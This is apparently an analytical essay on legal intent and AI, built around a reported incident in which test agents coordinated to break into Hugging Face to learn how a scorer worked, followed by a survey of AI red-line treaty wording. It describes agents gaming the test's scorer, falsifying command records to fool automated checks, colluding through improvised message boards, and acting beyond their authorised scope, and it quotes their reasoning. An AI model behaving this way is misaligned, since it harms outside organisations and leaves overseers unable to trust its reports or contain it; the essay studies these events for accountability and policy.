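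Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released. The agents ran their own commands on 41 workers (processes that handle jobs) in Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

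### What the agents were after

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any improperly obtained flag. So they looked for ways to fool it, and some thought that Hugging Face might have information about how the scorer worked.

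The agents attacked another company to get past a check that OpenAI had not included. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the scorer worked. They had AI agents of their own read the transcripts of 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons each one gave. An attacker could have several reasons:

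| Reason for joining | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

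The analysis assigned each attacker a single main reason, which was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30.

OpenAI's report describes the motive differently, stating that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The two accounts overlap, since most of the attackers were interested in both the solutions and how the test was scored, but the difference matters for prevention. If agents attack for answers, a developer can keep answers off other companies' servers, but telling agents how a test is scored might help if they attack to learn that.

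### How good the evidence of motive is

The evidence comes mostly from chains of thought, the text a model produces while working out what to do next. Investigators usually have no such record, and they had none of van Anraat's private reasoning about mustard gas. The agents' reasoning filled over a thousand long transcripts, and much of it was blunt. One agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

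Such text can still mislead, because a model may write down a reason that had little to do with what it did. The agents were also trying to make their records look innocent, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified records of commands. This probably doesn't overturn the finding about motive, because the falsifications the investigators found were small tests and the agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning. However, the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler cases.

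A more serious weakness is that copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues found that these readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and could not rule out that the readers had lied. One reader did not make clear that an attacker had been plainly deceptive. The researchers did not have time to check the 100 classifications carefully, and they thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. I therefore trust the order of the first two rows in the table much less than the finding that nearly all the attackers were looking for something that would help with the test.

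OpenAI also chose the investigation's period, limited verbatim passages from the agents' reasoning to 30, and could remove any non-public information. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on the seven questions. Six closely resembled ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators took no payment, and they state that the report notes every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called for editorial independence and for access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

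The investigators also could not run the main model again because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. This ruled out the most direct check on a stated motive. A researcher could have given the same tasks to new copies of the model in a sealed replica of the network, told half of them exactly how the scorer worked, and seen whether that half still attacked.

### Looking for an intent-holder

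OpenAI wanted a measurement, which the agents' attack on Hugging Face ruined. Its technical report calls the agents' actions "unintended", and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Neither investigation found evidence that anyone at the company wanted the break-in. There was also no outside user who might have lied about his purpose, as the spies who used Claude Code had done. OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and, in effect, the user. Those are three of the parties whose intent would usually be examined, but OpenAI did not intend the attack.

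That makes OpenAI's purpose easy to state, but its training had encouraged something slightly different. Training rewards a model for results, and OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy it and submitted the copy. The agent got the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's later review found that such cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident.

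A company that pays its sales staff only by the number of contracts they sign may be sincerely shocked when they lie to customers. It didn't want them to lie, but it paid for lies that produced contracts. OpenAI's position is similar, except that it was trying to find and correct such rewards and had fixed most of those it found. These rewards are evidence about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack and whether it was careless, but they don't show that it wanted an attack rather than an honest test.

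The agents' own records show a purpose, or something that works like one. They pursued a passing score and treated Hugging Face as a place to find information that would help them get it. One agent assigned work to others, who passed parts of it on, and a quarter of the 100 attackers in the sample cited an assignment or a division of labour. If the agents had been employees, a court would look for the person who gave the orders, but these assignments trace back only to other agents in the same test.

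Some agents also acted as if the limits applied to them. One concluded that the activity was malicious and didn't take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a compromised account because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), though many of the agents around it were breaking into servers. The investigators found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

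### Intention as a question about what would have changed the choice

Whether the agents intended the attack depends partly on how intention is defined. Some computer scientists have tried to define it without assuming anything about consciousness, by asking how an agent would have chosen if an outcome had been settled in advance.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe an agent by its beliefs about causes and effects, the probabilities it gives them, and a utility function, which scores how much it values each possible outcome. They assume the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. By their definition, roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

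They discuss two versions of the trolley problem. In the ordinary version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track where it will kill one man. The bystander would still pull the lever to save the five even if doing so made no difference to whether the one man died, so he doesn't intend the man's death. In the second version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. The bystander would not pull the lever if doing so had no effect on whether the trolley hit the man, because it could not then save anyone. He therefore intends the collision, though he may deeply regret it.

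In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on this work and correct what they regard as faults in it. One is that an agent could count as intending an outcome it didn't believe it could influence. Under their basic definition, an agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under an alternative action would make the alternative just as good.

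In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money without it. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. Lawyers call Bob's intent to collect the money direct intent. A broader notion, indirect intent, also covers side effects that are almost certain to follow from what someone directly intends.

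### A worked example

Suppose an agent values passing a test at 10. If it stays in its test environment and submits the best answer it can, it passes with probability 0.5, for an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5. The effort of breaking into another company subtracts 1, but the break-in reveals the scoring rule and raises the probability of passing to 0.9. The expected value is then 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so the agent breaks in.

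We can test whether the agent intended to learn the rule by imagining that it already has the rule. The ordinary route then also passes with probability 0.9 and is worth 9, more than the other route's 8. We can test whether it intended the damage to the other company by imagining that the same damage happens whichever route it takes. Neither value changes, because the agent has given the damage no weight.

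| What is assured in advance | Value of the ordinary route | Value of breaking in | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 8 | Break in |
| The agent learns the scoring rule | 9 | 8 | Ordinary route |
| The company suffers the damage | 5 | 8 | Break in |

So the agent intends to learn the rule, and the damage is only a side effect. It also intends to pass, because the ordinary route is worth 10 if the agent is sure to pass.

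The damage can remain a side effect even if the agent dislikes causing it. If harming the company subtracted 2 from the value of breaking in, breaking in would be worth 6 and the agent would still do it. If the harm subtracted more than 3, the agent would take the ordinary route. With these numbers, an agent that cares nothing for its victim and one that cares a little both break in, and neither intends the damage. A developer could change the agent's choice by training it to care more about harm to others, by giving it the rule, or by making the break-in harder.

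Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, reached much the same conclusion about the real agents, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). But this helps the agents only under a rule about damage. They meant to get Hugging Face's private data, so they would fail a rule against deliberately taking it. Similarly, the same conduct made Van Anraat an accomplice to war crimes but not to genocide. The agents would fare much worse under a standard of knowledge, which doesn't require wanting the result, because they wrote that the attack was out of scope.

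### Where the real agents are harder to fit

The example involves one motive, but nearly all the attackers in the sample had several. Ward and colleagues address such cases with the example of Alice, who gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her tax. No single benefit would be enough to make her give. Under their refined definition, an agent intends a set of outcomes if guaranteeing the whole set would make the alternative action just as good, but guaranteeing only part of it would not.

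Suppose an agent values information about the scorer at 4 and the solutions at another 4, and attacking has a downside of 1. Attacking to get both is worth 7. If the agent already has the scoring information, not attacking is worth only 4, so it still attacks. If it already has both, not attacking is worth 8, so it doesn't attack. The agent intended to obtain both, but a researcher who told such agents how the scorer worked, and saw them attack as often as before, might wrongly conclude that they had never cared about the scorer. The experiment would need a third group that received only the solutions and a fourth that received both.

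Intention is also hard to judge because it depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues give the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to murder him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill his uncle with the car, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. The agents in the ExploitGym test also misunderstood their situation. Anyone who modelled the test as OpenAI had actually set it up would find no reason for the agents to study the scorer, since the calculated flags would have passed. The reason the attack seemed useful to them can be found only in the transcripts.

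The attackers' intentions are hard to read from their behaviour alone. Ward and colleagues offer a purely behavioural definition of intention, but they show that it matches the one based on beliefs only if the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning roughly that it keeps choosing the best action when circumstances change. The attackers fell short of that. Many joined the break-in hoping to find something interesting, with no clear account of how it would help. Some ruined their own chances in order to gather information for the others. An analyst could assign the agents utilities that make this behaviour rational, such as a large value for helping their peers, but could do the same for almost any behaviour after seeing it.

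Some behavioural evidence doesn't depend on what the agents wrote. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages came from the 198 that no model had solved. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. This is consistent with the agents turning to unauthorised methods when the intended one failed. It doesn't show whether they wanted the scoring rule or the answers, since either would have helped an agent with an impossible task.

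Even a perfect result would not establish that a system is the kind of thing whose purpose ought to count in law. The definitions separate a means from a side effect, which a purpose test needs. But they also imply that a chess program, which nobody would prosecute, intends to capture a queen, because it would play another move if the queen were going to be captured anyway.

### Risky agents without intentions

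Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two law professors at Yale, would use objective standards instead of looking for the agent's purpose. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they point out that much of the law depends on what someone intended. AI agents, at least current ones, do not have intentions in the way that humans do, so if liability requires an intention, people who use AI might escape it by leaving the harmful act to the software. An abstract of their article calls the people who design, deploy and use AI "the real parties in interest".

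This would make the Hugging Face case much simpler, because a court would not have to decide whether the agents' main motive was the scorer or the stolen answers, or whether a chain of thought is sincere. It would ask what precautions a reasonable developer would have taken before running tens of thousands of persistent agents on hacking tasks with some of the usual safeguards off. It might go further and make even a careful developer pay for the damage, because the developer chose to run the risk and benefits from the test.

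OpenAI's later experiments would be useful evidence under the first approach. The company created a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get, which encourage it to stay within bounds. OpenAI would have to explain why it had not used something similar in July. It might answer that such instructions could have reduced the hacking ability it was trying to measure.

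A first reply to Ayres and Balkin is that some agent behaviour is close enough to human intention to matter legally. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies, and proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. Gervais and Nay don't want to make the system a legal person. The law firm Jones Walker explains that they separate a system's legal status from attribution, so a court could attribute its conduct to a developer, deployer or user.

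Under an objective standard, a court might treat the attack like a burst water pipe, as harm that somebody should have prevented. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, it could recognise that the agents chose a target and kept working on it for days, and then attribute that conduct to OpenAI. But this risks attributing a purpose to the company that it didn't have. I think that would be fair when deciding compensation, where the victim needs someone to pay, and unfair in a criminal trial, where a conviction is supposed to reflect what the accused wanted or knew.

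Another reply concerns the agents' design. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) regard AI agents as a new type of actor and want companies to design them to obey human laws. The July transcripts give this proposal some support, because many of the agents recognised that they were outside their authority. An agent trained to treat the limits of its authority as binding would have stopped there, as one of them did. Ayres and Balkin could accept the proposal as a precaution that a reasonable developer should take, so the two views are compatible on this point.

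Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract included in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for making AI agents accountable. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but it has worked through human officeholders who can be found, questioned and replaced. AI agents act without that legal status, and sometimes no responsible human can be identified. After the July attack, investigators could find OpenAI. If an unknown person had started the same agents with an open-weight model on rented computers, an objective standard would have been just as clear but much harder to enforce.

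The main drawback of Ayres and Balkin's proposal is that it replaces a purpose test rather than fixing it. A ban on attacking computers "for hostile purposes" would not cover OpenAI, whose purpose was to measure its models, and it would not clearly cover agents that wanted to pass a test. A rule based on foreseeability could cover the company, as the EU's ban on intimate images covers careless providers.

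### What a developer can still call unforeseeable

An objective standard protects a developer from blame for harm that nobody could reasonably have expected. OpenAI's report describes the agents' behaviour in similar terms, attributing it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It names three: impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that led other models astray.

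OpenAI's own chronology makes this hard to accept in full. On 8 May, an agent in training tried to get round a block on internet access so that it could complete a task OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. A few days later, agents began leaving each other messages. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were leaving each other messages, and advised that the run need not be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI paused some tests, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began within days.

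According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance in early July. That may excuse the individual leaders, but it is a weaker excuse for the company, because a reasonable organisation passes on such warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. A court should allow for hindsight, which makes the important alerts stand out from thousands of others. But the same test had caused a serious internal breach only days before OpenAI restarted it.

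The agents' hacking ability was not much of a surprise either. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post, argues that the attack took no more ability than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already known to have. In late July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. The scale of the cooperation was much less predictable, and a developer that expected one agent to cheat might reasonably not have expected 700 to organise.

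The disclosures that followed weaken such a defence. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). This showed that the problem was not limited to one OpenAI research model or one set of impossible tasks. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing. Wijk and colleagues link to it where they mention that other companies' agents have also used improvised message boards. After that, even the cooperation looks less like a freak event, and both developers and outside testers have been warned.

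Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame shows how much a warning can matter. They start with the difference an action makes to the probability of a bad outcome, compared with an alternative, using the probabilities the agent had before acting. They then reduce the result if the alternative would have cost more:

blame = (p − q) × (N − extra cost) / N

Here p is the probability of the outcome if the developer goes ahead, q is the lower probability if it takes the alternative, and N is a number larger than the cost of any option. A larger N gives cost less weight.

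Suppose a developer can run a test now or spend two weeks on better isolation first. Before the disclosures, it reasonably puts the chance of an outside breach at 10% if it goes ahead and 1% if it waits. If the delay has a cost of 2 and N is 10, its degree of blame for going ahead is 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.072. After reading about the other incidents, it should raise those chances to 40% and 4%. Its degree of blame for the same decision is then 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.288, four times as high, though neither the test nor the cost of delay has changed. These figures are invented, and no court calculates blame this way. A developer can't reduce its blame by ignoring reports of other incidents, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner excuse an agent that saw no risk only if that belief was reasonable.

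By 1 September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had reported that AI laboratories could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside test environments. A developer that runs a similar hacking test now would find it very hard to argue that an attack on an outside company was unforeseeable, even if it did not know which company the agents would choose. It would have a better argument if its agents did a different kind of harm. Wijk and colleagues found that the July agents worked hard to deceive automated checks but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. If agents in a later test blackmailed an employee to keep the test running, their developer could argue that the Hugging Face attack had given it little warning, unless its own training records showed otherwise.

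## How proposed AI red lines and treaties are worded

A treaty against hostile uses of AI would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Most proposed international limits on AI rely mainly on other tests, such as what a system can do, what effect it has, or how much computing went into training it. These limits are usually called red lines, meaning prohibitions that apply under any circumstances.

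### The operative words

The earliest of the four main proposals, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), came out of a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between AI scientists. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. That December, 76 experts discussed possible red lines in London at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records the ideas that had notable support there, though not full consensus.

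The fourth proposal is a draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until it is safe to do so. Artificial superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. One version of the treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Another, with different institutions, is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

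The Beijing, Global Call and Athens proposals all deal with weapons of mass destruction. In Beijing, the scientists agreed that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". "Actors" covers everybody, and the limit depends on how much the system improves their ability to design weapons, whatever their reasons. This is a test of effect, but a regulator who applied it before release would have to test the system's capability.

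The Global Call asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but its main text names none. Its organisers offered examples separately. After the launch, their example on weapons was a ban on the "deployment of AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". This is also a test of effect, but its threshold is lower because "facilitate" is not qualified by "substantially".

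The Athens red line mentions purpose but hardly depends on it. AI systems should not give information that "can assist malicious actors in developing CBRN weapons" (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear). A malicious actor has a hostile purpose by definition, but the word "can" means that an answer crosses the line if it could help such a person, whoever asked for it. One suggestion for applying the line is to stop models from generating any molecular structure that "could be used to manufacture" the agents in such weapons. Read literally, that covers thiodiglycol, the ink ingredient that van Anraat sold to Iraq.

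The Beijing statement and the early Global Call example also prohibit AI systems from violating the biological and chemical weapons conventions. This seems to bring back the general purpose criterion, but an AI system isn't a party to either treaty, and a court would still need to know whose purpose to examine.

Other red lines depend on capability alone. Under the Beijing statement, no system should "be able to" carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. Participants at Athens wanted publicly deployed advanced systems to be unable to generate child sexual abuse material. Article 5(1a) of the EU AI Act instead allows a capable system if its safeguards are good enough. The Athens line and the EU rule may be closer than they look, since one could argue that a system with a perfect filter is not "able" to produce the material.

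One Beijing red line could make the AI system's own purpose the one that counts. It forbids a system to "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence", which might refer to the system's aim or only to the effect of its actions. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a blog post on the OECD's AI website, gives the example of a system that gathers computing power to carry out a user's harmless request. The post suggests covering any action that "results in the AI system having a substantially greater capability to achieve goals". An inspector could apply this wording without judging the system's purpose, but it might also cover gathering computing power for the harmless request.

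MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence by capability, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but its main limits are on computation. States would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need reporting and approval. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, above which developers only face extra duties. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025.

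The proposals also differ in whom they bind. Many of the Beijing and Athens lines are addressed to the AI system, which can't sign a treaty or pay a fine, so somebody else has to be responsible for compliance. IDAIS calls for governments to register powerful models and for developers to show that they comply. Under the Global Call, governments would make the agreement and hold AI providers to it. MIRI's draft binds states, which would also have to stop companies and people on their territory from breaking its rules, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

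### Why the drafters avoid purpose

Neither a model's weights nor the chips that trained it show what it is for. Under the proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, inspectors could measure the chips' power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun declared work to check the declaration. These methods might distinguish training a new model from running an old one, but not a medical purpose from a hostile one.

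A purpose test also fails to cover accidents. Scher and colleagues compare their draft with the international ban on blinding laser weapons, which covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. They note that such wording does not stop anyone from making a dangerous system by accident. A company could build one while hoping to cure cancer. If a single accident might kill everyone, as MIRI's researchers fear, a rule that allows accidents is close to useless. Someone who thinks that outcome very unlikely has less reason to abandon a purpose test.

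Another worry is that good purposes are easy to claim. Athens participants discussed rejecting "intent-based justifications" for collecting people's data, because these make it too easy for companies to sideline those people's rights.

MIRI's draft limits computation rather than capability for a different reason. Scher and colleagues would have preferred a capability limit, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Testing it afterwards would be too late if the model were already dangerous.

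The draft brings purpose back as a presumption. Development that exceeds the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". If a hospital group used 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model to read scans and neglected to ask permission, the treaty would treat it as aiming to create superintelligence, even though it had no such aim.

The presumption matters because the draft permits "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes, against activities "aimed at" superintelligence. Such actions must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, which should rule out bombing the hospital's data centre. But the hospital's activity would still be presumed to be aimed at superintelligence, and the draft provides no express way to rebut that presumption.

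### The case for keeping it

Limits on capability and computation also stop harmless work, so MIRI's draft allows exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. Officials would grant these partly according to what the training was for, much like the permitted purposes in the Chemical Weapons Convention. One of the OECD blog post's examples contains a similar exception: a model must never give detailed bioweapons help to an "unauthorised user". This implies that someone authorises other users, presumably after asking why they need the help.

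Numerical limits also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years and 10²² in about 4.2 years, when anyone could train it without telling the treaty body.

The draft addresses this problem in two ways. Its technical body can change the limits quickly, and states must restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. Restricting research is a large sacrifice to make to keep a numerical limit meaningful, and a purpose test doesn't need either measure.

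A laboratory can also stay within every numerical limit while pursuing the banned aim. It might train a model with 9 × 10²³ operations, wait for better methods, and train again. Article I of MIRI's draft, in which states promise not to "seek to develop" superintelligence, would cover this laboratory most clearly. That wording concerns purpose, so an inspector would have to use the laboratory's plans and emails to show a violation.

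### The dispute over the Global Call

After the Global Call's launch, a critic argued online that hardly any of the organisers' examples contained a clear line. He thought a red line needs an identifiable threshold that triggers drastic action when crossed, and that AI systems had arguably breached the weapons example already. He also made up some bad proposals, such as red lines against AI that threatens jobs, spreads inaccurate information or uses scarce water, and said he couldn't see how they differed in kind from the real ones. He warned that people had signed the same text thinking they were supporting very different policies.

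One of the organisers replied that they had left the wording open on purpose. Even the core team had been unsure about particular red lines, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good. Including a specific red line in the main text would probably have made the project fail, so he wanted negotiators to settle the wording and a technical body to update the details. He accepted that grey areas were a problem but argued that even an arbitrary threshold can be useful. Aviation and nuclear regulators set a maximum yearly chance of disaster, he said, and having that limit matters more than a tenfold change in its value.

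The critic is right about the weapons example, because "facilitate" has no minimum and a chatbot that usefully explained one step of a synthesis might qualify. His point is stronger now that Anthropic sells a model it treats as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons. The organiser is right that a threshold can be arbitrary and still work, but his comparison only works if someone can estimate the chance of disaster. Engineers have decades of records on aircraft failures but nothing comparable for new AI models.

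The organiser also gave more precise examples, including OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's policy was to halt development at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's Astra reached that level of capability in 2026. Whether Astra crossed the organiser's line therefore depends on OpenAI's safeguards, and a treaty would have to specify who judges them.

### One model under four wordings

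Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and sells it for office work, coding and science. With its safeguards off, the model gives real help to someone making a nerve agent. The safeguards stop 95% of such requests, while the best competitor's safeguards stop 99.9%. The company doesn't want anybody to make a weapon, but one customer wants to make one.

A treaty could require states to enforce any of these rules:

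- **Hostile purpose:** nobody may develop, supply or use a model in order to make a weapon of mass destruction.
- **Foreseeable use:** nobody may supply a model without adequate safeguards if people will foreseeably use it to make such weapons.
- **Capability:** nobody may supply a model that substantially increases people's ability to make such weapons.
- **Compute:** nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.

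| Wording | Verdict | Evidence needed | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile purpose | The company complies and the customer does not | Messages, orders, purchases and witnesses | Careless suppliers and convincing liars escape |
| Foreseeable use without adequate safeguards | The company is probably in breach, because a competitor does much better | Tests of the safeguards, reports of misuse, comparison with other companies | Inspectors judge with hindsight, or companies block harmless science to be safe |
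| Capability | The company is in breach if inspectors switch the safeguards off, and perhaps not if they test the product as sold | Experiments that measure how much the model helps people | Medical researchers lose a useful model, while a model that hides its ability passes |
| Compute | The company is in breach, whatever the model can do | Chip records and declared training runs | The limit stops large harmless models and misses small dangerous ones |

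If the company improved its safeguards from 95% to 99.9%, it would have a much better defence under the foreseeability rule. The change would make no difference under the purpose and compute rules. It might help under the capability rule, but only if inspectors tested the product as sold.

The error in the last row can be very large. By the usual rule of thumb, training a specialised model with 10 million parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is less than 1/16,000 of the level at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft, and that level would be the same even if the model were useful only for designing poisons.

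### How a treaty body could check

A compute limit is the easiest of the four rules to verify, because inspectors can count chips. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes giving states 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would then update the register at least every 90 days. If inspectors couldn't verify what a registered cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Running at full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with small unregistered clusters would be slow unless somebody linked many of them together.

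Verifying the research limits would be more intrusive. The treaty body could interview AI researchers, monitor their whereabouts and place auditors in some organisations.

A treaty body could check capability with what The Future Society calls an uplift study, which compares people working alone, people with AI help, and AI working alone. Athens participants suggested it for manipulation, but the same design could test help with weapons if the volunteers did a harmless task of similar difficulty. Suppose 20 of 100 novices succeed alone and 35 of another 100 succeed with the model. The measured improvement is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 27. The result could also be too low if the model performed badly on purpose, and participants noted that some models already behave differently when they detect a test.

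The foreseeability rule requires tests of safeguards. If the safeguards stopped all of 3,000 randomly chosen weapons requests, inspectors could be about 95% confident that fewer than one such request in 1,000 would succeed. But *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* includes a good objection to relying on such figures, which is that people search for ways around safeguards. Someone who keeps rewording a request is not choosing at random, so inspectors would need skilled attackers of their own and records of what real users had managed to do.

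Inspectors would need witnesses and documents to establish a hostile purpose. MIRI's draft would help somewhat by requiring states to protect whistleblowers and to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of an approved request, up to 20 times a year in any one country. These measures might uncover a ministry's order to develop a weapon, but they have no realistic chance of finding one customer with a hostile purpose among millions. The company and the national police would have to do that.

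### Who has to prove it

IDAIS would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross a red line. This can change the verdict on the same evidence. Suppose a treaty treats an improvement of 10 percentage points or more as substantial. The uplift study above gave a range of 3 to 27 points, so an inspector couldn't prove that the model reaches the limit, and the company couldn't prove that it stays below. The company could sell the model if the inspector had the burden of proof, but not if the company had it.

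The burden of proof also affects who will pay for better evidence. A company that must prove compliance before selling its model has a reason to fund a larger study, while one that may sell until somebody proves a breach does not. In this case, a study with 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates would narrow the range to about 11 to 19, which would put the company in breach.

Requiring developers to prove that their models will stay within the lines could, for some red lines, amount to a ban on most current language models. The OECD blog post says that "probably they cannot" prove this, because nobody understands well enough how the models work. The post supports the requirement anyway, comparing it to the rule that a nuclear operator must prove a very low chance of failure before starting a reactor. That is a reasonable demand when failure could kill millions. But governments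 that accept it might be agreeing to a moratorium, and they may not want one for every item on a long list of red lines.

Shifting the burden of proof works less well for purpose. A developer can produce its own plans and contracts, but it can't prove that none of a million customers has a hostile aim. A state can more easily account for its own purposes, because it can open its ministries' files and laboratories. But it may refuse for reasons of military secrecy, and the treaty would have to specify whether refusal counts against it.

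The two versions of MIRI's draft treaty differ on whether training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need explicit approval. In the website version, a run may start if the treaty body has not responded after 30 days, although the body can extend its review. In the version by Scher and colleagues, no run may start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. Either country's inspectors can refuse, so each government could use safety as a reason to delay the other's work, or a third country's.

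The draft's presumption about aims would be fairer if a state could rebut it. The government responsible for the hospital could hand over the training code and data to show that the model was only for reading scans. MIRI's researchers might object that a state secretly building superintelligence would use the review to gain time. To address this, the treaty could require the state to pause the training run and let inspectors monitor the chips during the review.
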